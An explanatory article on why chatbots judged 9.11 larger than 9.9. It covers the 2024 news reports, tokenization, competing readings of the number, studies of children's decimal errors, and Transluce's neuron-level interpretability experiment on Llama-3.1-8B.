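# Why language models judged 9.11 larger than 9.9

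## The wrong answer and the terms needed to explain it

In 2024, many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answered "9.11" when asked "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" The right answer is 9.9 because of place value, the rule that a digit's worth depends on its position. The first digit after the decimal point counts tenths and the second counts hundredths, so 9.9 is 9 + 9/10, while 9.11 is 9 + 1/10 + 1/100. The comparison is easier if 9.9 is written as 9.90, which has the same value and is 0.79 more than 9.11. A whole number with more digits is always larger (11 is more than 9), but this rule doesn't hold for digits after a decimal point.

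The mistake drew attention because the same models could do much harder mathematics. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce also made it a test case for interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models. Transluce reported that switching off parts of one model associated with Bible verses and dates made the model much better at such comparisons. Whether the model in any sense believed that 9.11 was larger is a separate, harder question.

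### The episode of July 2024

The question came out of a Chinese television singing contest. On the July 13, 2024 episode of *Singer*, the pop star Sun Nan took third place with 13.8% of the vote, just ahead of the American singer Chanté Moore with 13.11%. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans* reports that a group of viewers then complained on social media that 13.11% was higher and Moore should have finished above Sun. In one online poll, 92% of 5,191 respondents chose 13.8 as the larger number and 8% chose 13.11. About 400 people therefore made the same mistake the chatbots would soon make, although a self-selected poll is a poor guide to how common it is.

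Other viewers asked chatbots to settle the question. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, asked twelve leading models whether 9.9 or 9.11 was larger, and eight answered 9.11. Sixth Tone lists ChatGPT, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi among the eight. The chatbots of Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent answered correctly. According to TechNode, Baidu's chatbot found that the whole-number parts were equal and then compared the fractional parts, while Tencent's subtracted 9.9 from 9.11 and got a negative number.

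The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a republished South China Morning Post report, describes a second round of tests with slightly different results. Kimi was wrong again at first. Doubao, which Yicai had recorded as wrong, was right and gave an example about dollars. Alibaba's model ran Python code to get its answer, so the language model did not do the comparison itself. The eight-out-of-twelve result is probably best treated as a record of particular conversations and only a loose measurement of the models.

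English-language models did no better. The question spread on X after posts by Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer (someone who works on how to phrase requests to models) at Scale AI. The Star reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral AI all answered 9.11. Goodside commented that developers had by then mitigated well-known weaknesses such as bad arithmetic so thoroughly that "the remaining errors are newly shocking to users". In *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reported that GPT-4o no longer made the error on August 20, but others kept getting it.

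### Later models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and users reported that it could not solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is again 0.79. The reports were right about one version of GPT-5 and mostly wrong about the others. In the forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* a user ran the equation fifty times on each of four versions:

| Version | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-chat-latest | 4 |
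| gpt-5, minimal reasoning | 47 |
| gpt-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 50 |
| gpt-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 50 |

Another participant pointed to a likely reason, which is that gpt-5-chat-latest was the only one of the four that was not a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its working before answering. The counts are informal and come from one user, but the gap between 4 and 47 is far too wide to be chance.

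In the same thread, the chat version got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong and 5.90 − 5.11 right. A year earlier, Sixth Tone had reported that ChatGPT did better at comparing 13.80 with 13.11 than 13.8 with 13.11. When both numbers have two digits after the point, comparing those digits as whole numbers (90 against 11) gives the same order as place value, so a model that confuses the two methods will still get the order right.

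United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes how Microsoft's office version of GPT-5 solved a similar equation, 10.9 = x + 10.11. One mode returned −0.21, while another wrote and ran Python code and returned the correct answer, 0.79. A negative x would mean that 10.9 is smaller than 10.11, which is the same error as judging 9.9 smaller than 9.11. The wrong answer is also exactly 1 less than the correct one. A person would get −0.21 by subtracting the hundredths correctly (90 − 11 = 79) and then borrowing a 1 that the subtraction does not need.

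There is little evidence on how the models of 2026 answer the bare question. On Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a web page that polls several models at once, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly. But each model answered only once, which is weak evidence when a model can be right in just 4 runs out of 50. The models may also have seen the question before, because it is now famous. Wu Yiquan, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, suggested in The Star's report that some models do well on maths tests because similar questions were already in their training data. By 2026 that could easily apply to 9.11 itself, and Claude Fable 5's reply to the poll described "the common mistake" of treating the two as version numbers.

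Less famous comparisons are more informative. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on basic number tasks, including comparisons of decimals of increasing length. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above 90% accuracy up to much longer decimals than the other two did. Recent models therefore still make mistakes on decimals, but in these results the mistakes appear as the decimals get longer, and 9.11 is short. Ni also writes that state-of-the-art models frequently assert that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but gives this as an illustration and did not test the pair on the three models. The claim looks more like one repeated from 2024 than a finding about 2026 models.

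Smaller open models have trouble with close comparisons in general. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports how well models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families compare quantities with units, such as lengths in metric and imperial measures. Accuracy was high when the two quantities were far apart and fell steadily as the difference approached zero. Since 9.9 is only about 9% larger than 9.11, the pair may be hard partly for this reason. However, closeness alone does not explain why models favoured 9.11.

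### How a model arrives at an answer

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into **tokens**, chunks that a language model processes as single units, so the model receives 9.11 as a series of tokens rather than as a quantity. Ni gives "9", "." and "11" as a common split of 9.11, and "9", "." and "9" as the split of 9.9. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and nothing in the entry for "11" marks it as eleven, let alone as eleven hundredths. The model has to learn from its training text what "11" means after a point.

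Ni treats this split as the source of the error. The split makes the error possible, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause. The forum user who ran the GPT-5 counts also found that gpt-5-chat-latest solved the equation about 10% of the time when the prompt took up three lines and about 45% of the time when the same words were on one line, even though the digits of 5.11 were the same in both.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of **layers**, each of which revises them. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes the information at each position separately (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

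The attention part contains several **attention heads** that work in parallel. Each head calculates how much weight to give the current position and every earlier one, then uses those weights to combine information from these positions. This lets the model take account of the "9" and the "." when it processes "11". Without attention, the model would process that token in the same way as the "11" in "11 apples".

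The feed-forward part consists of **neurons**. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies the numbers at one position by learned weights, adds up the products and converts the sum into a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that activation, to the list of numbers at the same position. A neuron that is strongly active on "11" can therefore make some later outputs more likely and others less likely. Switching a neuron off means setting its activation to zero, so that it adds nothing.

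Lindsey and colleagues describe neurons as typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron has several seemingly unrelated functions, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore also look for **features**, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable in the text. A feature may be one neuron or a particular combination of many. For example, a model could have a feature that becomes active on "11" in a list of dates.

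A feature's label is only a guess until someone tests it by changing the feature's activation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced its completion, "Austin", through features for Texas. When they suppressed those features and activated features for California, the output became "Sacramento".

After the last layer the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

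P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The program running the model then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. If the reply opens with the number, the first two tokens are "9" and "." either way, and the answer depends on whether the third is "11" or "9". If the score for "11" is higher by 1 and every other token has a negligible probability, a random draw gives "11" about 73% of the time and "9" about 27%. A small change in the scores can therefore change the usual answer. Random draws can also produce different answers to the same question on different runs, which is probably part of the reason Sixth Tone got "seemingly random" replies from ChatGPT about 13.8 and 13.11.

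A language model generates each token from all the tokens before it in the conversation. If a reply opens with "9.11 is larger", the model generates the explanation from text that already contains the mistake. Google's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from another sum. The correct result was −25, but Gemma 4 output −1 in its first tokens, went through the steps, reached −25 and appended a correction. Earlier messages have the same kind of influence. In the United Nations University test, GPT-5 first solved 10.9 = x + 10.11 correctly, but after GPT-4o gave the wrong answer of −0.21 in the same session, GPT-5 gave −0.21 as well.

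One remedy is to have the model reason before it answers. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024), which started from the 9.11 question, compared prompts that ask for the answer first with prompts that ask for the reasoning first, and found that models responded inconsistently to the two. More reasoning does not always help, though. When Ni switched Gemini 3 from minimal to extended reasoning, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on unusually long inputs but fell from 92.5% to 86.4% on inputs of ordinary length.

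A model that produces one token at a time can still prepare later tokens in advance. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for a candidate rhyme word were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the line that would end with it. A model could likewise be preparing 9.11 as its answer before it produces the first "9", and the order of the printed tokens would not reveal this.

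Most of what a model learns about strings like 9.11 comes from the first stage of training, in which developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This stage produces a **base model**, which continues documents. Given the question about 9.11, it may produce an answer or another quiz question. Developers turn a base model into a **chat model** by training it further on example conversations, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi tested in 2024 were all chat models. Further training changes how a model replies but does not necessarily fix how it handles numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* found that accuracy dropped on close pairs in all five base models and in the two models trained further to follow instructions.

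## Ways of reading "9.11" and the order each implies

In the text that language models learn from, a string like 9.11 can be a measurement, a software version, a date in September or November, a Bible verse or a section number in a manual. Each reading has its own rule for which of two strings comes later. A model that has learned all the rules can get a question about numbers wrong by applying a rule that works for another kind of text.

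### The readings as ordering rules

Let *a* be the number before the point, *b* the digits after the point read as a whole number, and *k* the count of those digits. For 9.11, *a* is 9, *b* is 11 and *k* is 2. For 9.9, *a* and *b* are both 9 and *k* is 1. The readings then work as follows:

- A decimal has the value *a* + *b*/10ᵏ, which makes 9.9 larger.
- The whole-number reading compares *a* first and, if there is a tie, compares *b*. It ignores *k*. Since 11 is more than 9, 9.11 is larger.
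- Software versions follow the same procedure as the whole-number reading, so version 9.11 comes out after 9.9 and 9.10.
- Section numbers do too. Section 9.11 of a manual is two headings after section 9.9.
- Chapter and verse also compare *a* and then *b*. Matthew 9:11 is two verses after Matthew 9:9.
- A month.day date compares the month *a* and then the day *b*, which puts September 11 after September 9.
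- A day.month date compares *b* before *a*, because the month now comes second. It puts 9 November after 9 September.

9.9 is larger only if the two strings are read as decimals. A model that answers 9.11 could be reading them as dates, verse numbers or version numbers, or it could just be comparing 11 with 9. All of these give the same answer, so this pair alone can't show which one the model used.

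The decimal and whole-number readings can disagree only if the two numbers have the same *a* but different values of *k*. When *k* is the same, the decimal rule divides both values of *b* by the same power of ten, which leaves their order unchanged. This fits the earlier reports that models did better with 13.80 and 5.90 than with 13.8 and 5.9.

### Pairs that separate the readings

Other pairs are more useful because some strings have no meaning under some readings. There is no thirteenth month, so 13.13 is not a date in either order. The table shows which number is larger or later under each reading, with a dash where at least one of the two strings has no meaning.

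| Pair | Decimal | Whole number, version or section | Chapter and verse | Month.day | Day.month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 and 9.11 | 9.9 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 9.9 and 9.13 | 9.9 | 9.13 | 9.13 | 9.13 | – |
| 13.8 and 13.11 | 13.8 | 13.11 | 13.11 | – | 13.11 |
| 13.9 and 13.13 | 13.9 | 13.13 | 13.13 | – | – |
| 9.9 and 9.45 | 9.9 | 9.45 | 9.45 | – | – |
| 9.9 and 9.111 | 9.9 | 9.111 | – | – | – |
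| 9.05 and 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| 10.9 and 9.11 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 9.11 |

Verse 9:45 exists in Luke but not in Matthew, and no chapter 9 in the Bible has 111 verses. The last row is the only one where reading the numbers as day.month dates gives an answer that no other reading gives, because 9 November is later than 10 September.

Comparing error rates on such pairs can help show which reading causes the mistake. If a model's error depends on reading 9.11 as a date, it should make fewer errors on 13.9 and 13.13. If reading it as a verse also contributes, the model should make fewer still on 9.9 and 9.111. Equal error rates on all the pairs would suggest that a general whole-number reading is enough to cause the error. The gap between the two numbers needs to be about the same in each pair, because models do worse on close comparisons. The gap is 0.79 for the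 original pair, 0.77 for 13.9 and 13.13, and 0.789 for 9.9 and 9.111, so these three match well. The gap between 9.9 and 9.45 is only 0.45, so extra errors there could come from closeness.

Reading the numbers as versions, reading them as section numbers, and simply comparing 11 with 9 all apply the same rule, so no pair of numbers can distinguish between them. Distinguishing them requires rewording the question or examining the model's internals.

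The news reports from 2024 cover only two of these pairs, 9.9 with 9.11 and 13.8 with 13.11. The second pair, from the singing contest, cannot be month.day dates, yet Sixth Tone got "seemingly random" answers from ChatGPT. The error therefore probably does not require the American date format or an association with the September 11 attacks, although these could make it more likely. The equations that GPT-5 got wrong are less informative, because 5.11 and 10.11 could be dates in either month.day or day.month order. Ni tested much longer decimals but reported accuracy, which does not show what rule a model followed when it was wrong.

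### The version-number conjecture

Many people's first guess was that the models had confused decimals with software versions. One reason to take this reading more seriously than some others is that people write versions with a point, while in English, Bible references usually have a colon and American dates a slash. Models also learn from a great deal of code and technical writing. But people usually call a version newer or later, and seldom bigger, so the wording of the original question does not suggest versions.

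Liang (2025) argues in *9.9 vs 9.11*, a post on the blog of the prompt-testing tool 16x Eval, that the bare question is ambiguous and the model has to guess the context. In July 2025, Liang asked several models which number was bigger and, in a separate prompt, which version was bigger. All the models treated the first question as maths and answered 9.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered 9.9 to the second question, where the right answer is 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9.11, but its explanation treated the version number as a decimal.

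Liang thinks developers had fixed the maths question and, in doing so, pushed models too far towards maths. The test shows that models can choose the wrong reading in either direction. It gives little evidence about why the 2024 models made the original error, because Liang did not ask them the version question. If they had answered 9.11 to both prompts, the conjecture would be more plausible, though a plain whole-number reading would produce the same answers.

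The models' own explanations are not much help either. When Claude Fable 5 mentioned version numbers, it could have been repeating an explanation that people had been giving online for two years. The neuron experiment described in the next section is better evidence, and it pointed to Bible verses and dates as well as phone versions.

### The same error in children

Schoolchildren made this mistake long before chatbots did, and research on them shows that the whole-number reading can arise without the influence of version or verse numbers. In *Sur deux règles implicites utilisées dans la comparaison de nombres décimaux positifs*, Léonard and Grisvard (1981) asked 134 French pupils, aged nearly 14 on average, to order ten numbers, including 12.4, 12.04 and 12.113. All the pupils handled the part before the decimal point correctly, but 39% made at least one mistake with the digits after it.

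Of 130 errors, 80 (62%) fitted the whole-number reading, for example putting 12.113 above 12.4 because 113 is more than 4. Another 21 (16%) fitted the opposite rule, that the number with more digits after the point is smaller. The remaining 29 fitted neither. Léonard and Grisvard suggested that pupils keep the whole-number rule because it usually works. It gives the right answer whenever the parts before the point differ or the decimals have the same length, so a pupil who uses it is often praised for the answer.

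In a second study, Grisvard and Léonard (1983), in *Résurgence de règles implicites dans la comparaison de nombres décimaux*, identified another rule. Some pupils knew that a number with a zero straight after the point is small, and otherwise compared the digits as whole numbers. This third rule is hard to detect with pairs, because whenever a pair brings the zero into play the rule gives the right answer. Three numbers are enough to separate all the rules:

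| Rule | Order of 4.06, 4.249 and 4.3, smallest first |
|---|---|
| Place value (correct) | 4.06, 4.249, 4.3 |
| Whole-number rule | 4.3, 4.06, 4.249 |
| More digits means smaller | 4.249, 4.06, 4.3 |
| Zero first, then whole-number rule | 4.06, 4.3, 4.249 |

Three numbers also make lucky guesses less likely, because a random ordering matches a given rule only one time in six, compared with half the time for a pair. Triplets would also work for testing a language model, and this affects how to interpret the leading-zero row in the earlier table. A model that correctly puts 9.1 above 9.05 may understand place value, or it may have learned only that a zero after the point makes a number small.

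Resnick and colleagues later gave the rules the English names that most researchers use. Under the **whole-number rule**, 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Under the **fraction rule**, the number with more digits is smaller. The **zero rule** starts with a check for a zero. *Preservice Teachers' Construction of Decimal Numbers* (Putt, 1994) reports that the three rules accounted for 89% of the mistakes in a 1985 French study by Sackur-Grisvard and Léonard. The fraction rule's name reflects its likely origin, since a child who has learned that hundredths are smaller than tenths may conclude that any number of hundredths is smaller than any number of tenths.

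How common each rule is depends on the country. Baturo and Cooper (1995), in *Strategies for comparing decimal numbers with the same whole-number part*, set the results that Resnick and colleagues published in 1989 beside their own from Brisbane. The figures are the percentages of pupils who mainly used each rule:

| Group | Pupils | Whole-number rule | Zero rule | Fraction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
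| United States, Grade 6 | 17 | 35% | 0% | 18% |
| Israel, Grade 5 | 21 | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| France, Grade 4 | 37 | 41% | 11% | 8% |
| France, Grade 5 | 38 | 18% | 24% | 3% |
| Brisbane, Grade 5 | 130 | 25% | 8% | 6% |

Resnick and colleagues had predicted that the fraction rule would be more common in the United States and Israel, where schools taught fractions well before decimals, than in France, where decimals came first. The results fit the prediction, although groups of 17 and 21 pupils are very small. If the explanation is right, a child's mistakes depend on what the child learned first.

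In the Brisbane results, accuracy also depended heavily on the pair being compared. About 91% of the pupils correctly chose 9.64 over 9.5, where the whole-number rule gives the right answer. Only 58.5% chose 0.5 over 0.36, and just half chose 0.2 over 0.10. The rule gives the wrong answer for both of those pairs, as it does for 9.9 and 9.11.

The largest of these studies, Steinle and Stacey's *A Longitudinal Study of Students' Understanding of Decimal Notation*, tested over 3,000 students in Melbourne between 1995 and 1999, many of them several times. Students circled the larger number in each of 30 pairs. The shorter decimal is larger in five of the pairs, such as 4.8 and 4.63, and the longer decimal is larger in another five, such as 0.75 and 0.5. A student who follows the whole-number rule should get the first five all wrong and the second five all right, while a student who follows the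 fraction rule should do the reverse.

Most students fit these patterns. In 3,531 tests from 1997, the most common result was 5 and 5, followed by 0 and 5 and then 5 and 0. The other 33 combinations accounted for 28% of the tests. This is strong evidence that the children were following rules rather than guessing. Testing a single pair, such as 9.11 and 9.9, could not have provided that evidence.

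In the University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions*, the share of students who usually chose the longer decimal as the larger fell from 74% in Year 4 to 5% in Year 10. The share who usually chose the shorter one stayed between 8% and 19%. Only 70% of Year 10 students did well enough to count as experts, and even that figure overstates how many understood decimals, since a student can follow a correct procedure without knowing why it works.

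Adults who get decimals wrong seem to err mostly in the opposite direction from the chatbots. Putt asked trainee teachers in Australia and the United States to order 0.606, 0.0666, 0.6, 0.66 and 0.060. Of 704 trainees, 344 got the order wrong, and 256 of those thought 0.6 was the largest. Only three chose 0.0666, the answer the whole-number rule gives. People who use the fraction rule would get the 9.11 question right for the wrong reason, so one correct answer from a model doesn't prove that it understands decimals. The result also makes it less likely that models copied the error from adults who made it in writing, although some of the Chinese viewers did make it.

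A person can also hold a wrong rule alongside a correct one. Grisvard and Léonard gave pupils aged about 14 some pairs on which the whole-number rule fails. The pupils made errors on 3% of pairs shown alone and 27% of the same kind of pair within a list of ten numbers. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* describes children who hold contradictory ideas and use them according to circumstances. The models' behaviour was more like this than like following a fixed rule, since they could handle decimals in much harder problems and still fail on the bare comparison.

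According to the same summary, some children think of 4.63 as 4 wholes and 63 of another unit, much like dollars and cents or goals and behinds in Australian Rules football, and expect 4.10 to come after 4.9. These children get the whole-number rule from a familiar two-part system, which is roughly the version-number conjecture about models. Others just apply the rule for whole numbers to the digits after the point. A model could have made the error for either reason, and we can't tell which from the research on children.

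### The tokenization explanation

Another explanation attributes the error to how the number is split into tokens, rather than to how "9.11" is read. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters that occur together most often, without regard to place value. In Ni's account, the model compares the final tokens, "11" and "9", and so picks 9.11. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) also attributes the failure largely to tokenization, and proposes tokens that explicitly label the magnitude of each group of digits.

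Tokenization affects how well models do arithmetic. *Tokenization counts* (2024) used separators to make a model group the digits of long numbers from the right, so that 8302080 became 8#302#080. Accuracy improved, and the choice between a comma and another symbol made little difference. The grouping seems to have mattered more than how familiar the number looked.

The tokenization explanation for 9.11 is incomplete. Tokens don't encode size, so a model comparing "11" with "9" has no reason to favour "11" unless it has already learned that eleven is more than nine. It must have learned this from text about whole numbers, or about other things that people count in order, such as versions and verses. Tokenization therefore produces the wrong answer only when combined with a whole-number reading, and it doesn't explain where that reading comes from or why the model uses it here.

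Some models do not have the "11" token that the explanation requires. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Llama-3 has a single token for 10, but Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi split it into separate digits. For a model that splits numbers this way, 9.11 ends in "1" and "1", and comparing the first digit after the point (1 against 9) gives the right answer. The Star reported that a model from Mistral AI judged 9.11 larger in 2024. If that model also split numbers into digits, it made the error without receiving "11" as a token.

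The most direct test of tokenization's role is to keep the number tokens the same and change the text around them. Liang's two prompts come close to this. They differ by one word, "version", well before the numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer from 9.9 to 9.11. Similarly, GPT-5's accuracy in the forum test depended on the line breaks in the prompt. If tokenization alone determined the answer, neither change should have had any effect.

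One objection is that the tokens may not have stayed the same, because Ni notes that a tokenizer can split the same number differently depending on the characters next to it. This could matter for the line breaks, but probably not for Liang's prompts, where the characters on either side of both numbers are identical. Printing the tokens for each prompt would settle the point. A better objection is that Liang reports single answers, and a model that samples its output at random could have changed its answer anyway.

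Further training is another test, because it changes the model but not the tokenizer. Ni reports that training existing models on number comparisons helps partially, and most on the formats used in the training, so a model can improve with the same tokens. Ni also cites the differences between GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on long decimals as support for the tokenization account, but these models differ in their training data and much else besides their tokenizers.

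Tokenization most likely makes the wrong comparison easy. A model that receives "11" as one unit can compare eleven with nine directly, whereas a model that receives two separate digits has to combine them first. Whether a model makes this comparison depends on the rest of the text and on what the model has learned. In Transluce's experiment, for example, switching off neurons improved Llama-3.1-8B's answers without any change to the tokenizer.

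## The neuron experiment on Llama-3.1-8B

*Monitor*, an October 2024 technical demonstration by Meng and colleagues at Transluce, presents a tool of the same name that shows which neurons are active while a model answers a question and lets the user switch groups of them off. The team used it to examine one wrong answer about 9.8 and 9.11, guessed which neurons contributed to the error, and then tested the guess on 320 pairs of numbers.

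The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Anyone can download its weights, which researchers need to read or change the activations. Transluce (2024) also published the code for its tool, Monitor. In a December 2024 workshop talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt listed the decimal error among the puzzling behaviours that Transluce had studied with it.

### Neurons instead of features

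Because neurons are typically polysemantic, many researchers would have looked for features instead. Their usual tool is a **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. The rewriting step is

**f** = *g*(W(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

where **x** is the list of numbers from the model, W, **b** and **c** are values the SAE learns, and *g* is a function that typically turns negative results into zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, a common size of SAE turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features. If the training goes well, each feature tracks one recognisable thing.

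*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the companion report to *Monitor*, found descriptions of neurons good enough to be useful, so Transluce could study single neurons without training SAEs. Neurons are also part of the model itself, whereas an SAE only approximates the model's activations.

Later work at Transluce and Stanford supports the choice of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small set of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B could account for a grammatical skill, choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked the neurons by how much each contributed to the verb choice, then fixed all but the top-ranked ones at their average activation. With only about 200 neurons left to vary, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. When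 they fixed only those 200, the preference almost disappeared. An equal number of SAE features did no better.

The results of that study depended heavily on how the researchers ranked the neurons and where they measured them. Measuring each neuron's activation directly gave sets about 100 times smaller than measuring the combined output of the feed-forward part. The result concerns verbs and is not direct evidence about decimals, but it makes it more plausible that a few hundred neurons could have a large effect on an answer.

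### How the neurons got their descriptions

Monitor depends on a database with a short description of every neuron in the feed-forward layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 of these neurons each, or 458,752 in total, which is far too many to examine by hand.

These neurons are a little more complicated than the simplest design. Each one has two sets of weights, and its activation is a product:

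*a* = SiLU(**w**₁ · **z**) × (**w**₂ · **z**)

Here **z** is the list of numbers that enters the feed-forward part at one token position, and SiLU(*x*) = *x*/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to *x* when *x* is large and positive and close to zero when *x* is large and negative. If the first sum, **w**₁ · **z**, is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when the second sum is 3 and about −5.3 when the second sum is −3. A neuron can therefore have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the two can correspond to different kinds of text. One neuron that Choi and colleagues found had strongly negative activations on text about Portland and Puget Sound, on the west coast of the United States, and strongly positive ones on phrases such as "east coast".

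For this reason each neuron has two descriptions, one for each direction. To produce them, Choi and colleagues ran short extracts from a million chatbot conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web pages through the model. For each direction of each neuron, they kept the extracts with the most extreme activations. They then gave 10 to 20 of these extracts, with the most active tokens marked, to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further for this task, and it wrote a phrase describing what the extracts had in common. It made 25 attempts for each direction.

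To choose among the 25 descriptions, the researchers used a second model, called a simulator, which was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had trained to predict activations from a description. For example, given the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" and the text "Submissions are due September 1st", it outputs a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. If a description is accurate, these predictions should rise and fall with the neuron's real activations.

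A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations on extracts the describing model had not seen. A score of 1 means the predicted activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and a score near 0 means the description does not help predict them. For each direction, the researchers used 20 extracts with extreme activations and 5 random ones. The random extracts lower the scores of vague descriptions, which would lead the simulator to predict activity almost everywhere.

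The scores can separate descriptions that look equally reasonable to a reader. For one neuron in the last layer, a candidate description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responded to the spelling of words like "stable" rather than their meaning.

Choi and colleagues also compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, who spent six hours describing 100 randomly chosen neurons and could revise each description to raise its score. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the automatic one scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. This comparison may favour the automatic descriptions, because the simulator was trained on descriptions of the same kind. When the simulator was a larger model without that training, the averages were 0.38 and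 0.34. The automatic descriptions are probably about as good as a careful person's, but neither kind is very precise, since even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in activation.

The whole database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. About 0.4% of the descriptions are Bible-related, which amounts to at least 1,800 neurons.

A neuron described as Bible-related may also be active on other text. Choi and colleagues noticed "bible" neurons in Monitor that were active on examples unrelated to the Bible, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports many similar mismatches between neurons and their explanations.

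### How Monitor ranks and groups neurons

Even a short question produces some activity in very many neurons, so Monitor has to select which ones to display. It can rank them by activation or by attribution.

Raw activations are hard to compare because an activation of 2 may be extreme for one neuron and ordinary for another. Monitor therefore uses a normalised score, which measures an activation relative to that neuron's usual values. A high score means that the neuron is unusually active, but not necessarily that it affects the answer. For example, a gravity neuron could be very active on 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared, without making either 9.11 or 9.9 more likely as the answer.

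Attribution estimates this effect on the answer. The user picks an output token *t*, and Monitor multiplies each neuron's activation *a* by the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the rate at which log P(*t*) changes as the activation changes:

attribution = *a* × ∂ log P(*t*) / ∂*a*

If that rate stayed the same down to an activation of zero, the attribution would equal the log-probability the token would lose if the neuron were off. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.15 has an attribution of 0.3. If the model gives the token "11" a probability of 73%, switching the neuron off should multiply that probability by e⁻⁰·³, or about 0.74, reducing it to about 54%. A negative attribution means the neuron makes the token less likely.

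The formula is easier to interpret when only two tokens are possible. If these are "11" and "9", with scores *z*₁₁ and *z*₉ before the softmax, the gradient works out as

∂ log P(11) / ∂*a* = P(9) × (∂*z*₁₁/∂*a* − ∂*z*₉/∂*a*)

A neuron that raises both scores equally has an attribution of zero, however active it is, because it does not favour either answer. Because P(9) is a factor in every attribution, all the attributions are close to zero when the model is almost certain of "11", including those of the neurons that made it certain. Attributions are therefore better for comparing neurons on one output than for comparing one output with another.

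Attribution is quick to calculate because a single backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons. Switching off 458,752 neurons one at a time would require 458,752 separate runs. But the estimate can be wrong, because the rate usually changes as the activation moves to zero. In their later work, Arora and colleagues still multiplied an activation by a gradient, but took the gradient from a copy of the model with linear approximations in place of the nonlinear steps. On the verb task, this gave better rankings than an older method that needed ten backward passes.

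Monitor then groups the selected neurons by topic. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, who used the tool to study the same model's responses to 54 moral questions, describe the grouping as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini shortens and simplifies the description of each neuron.
2. Another OpenAI model converts each shortened description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings.
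3. A clustering algorithm compares the embeddings by cosine distance, which is 0 for two lists that point in the same direction and 1 for two that are at right angles. It repeatedly merges the closest groups and stops when the average distance between the groups would exceed 0.6.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each cluster and rates how similar its members are, from 1 (most similar) to 7.

A cluster title therefore summarizes several descriptions, each of which summarizes text extracts. Choi and colleagues scored the descriptions against real activations but did not score the titles this way. They also mention that the grouping sometimes failed to produce informative clusters.

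On the moral questions, the clusters often matched the wording of the prompt. Clusters about physical restraint appeared when a prompt contained the words "tied up", and mathematical clusters appeared when it contained "rank". A September 11 cluster would therefore be unsurprising when a question contains 9.11. A list of clusters can't show whether those neurons affect the answer. Dasdan and colleagues did not switch any neurons off, and they make no claim that the neurons in their own clusters affect the answers.

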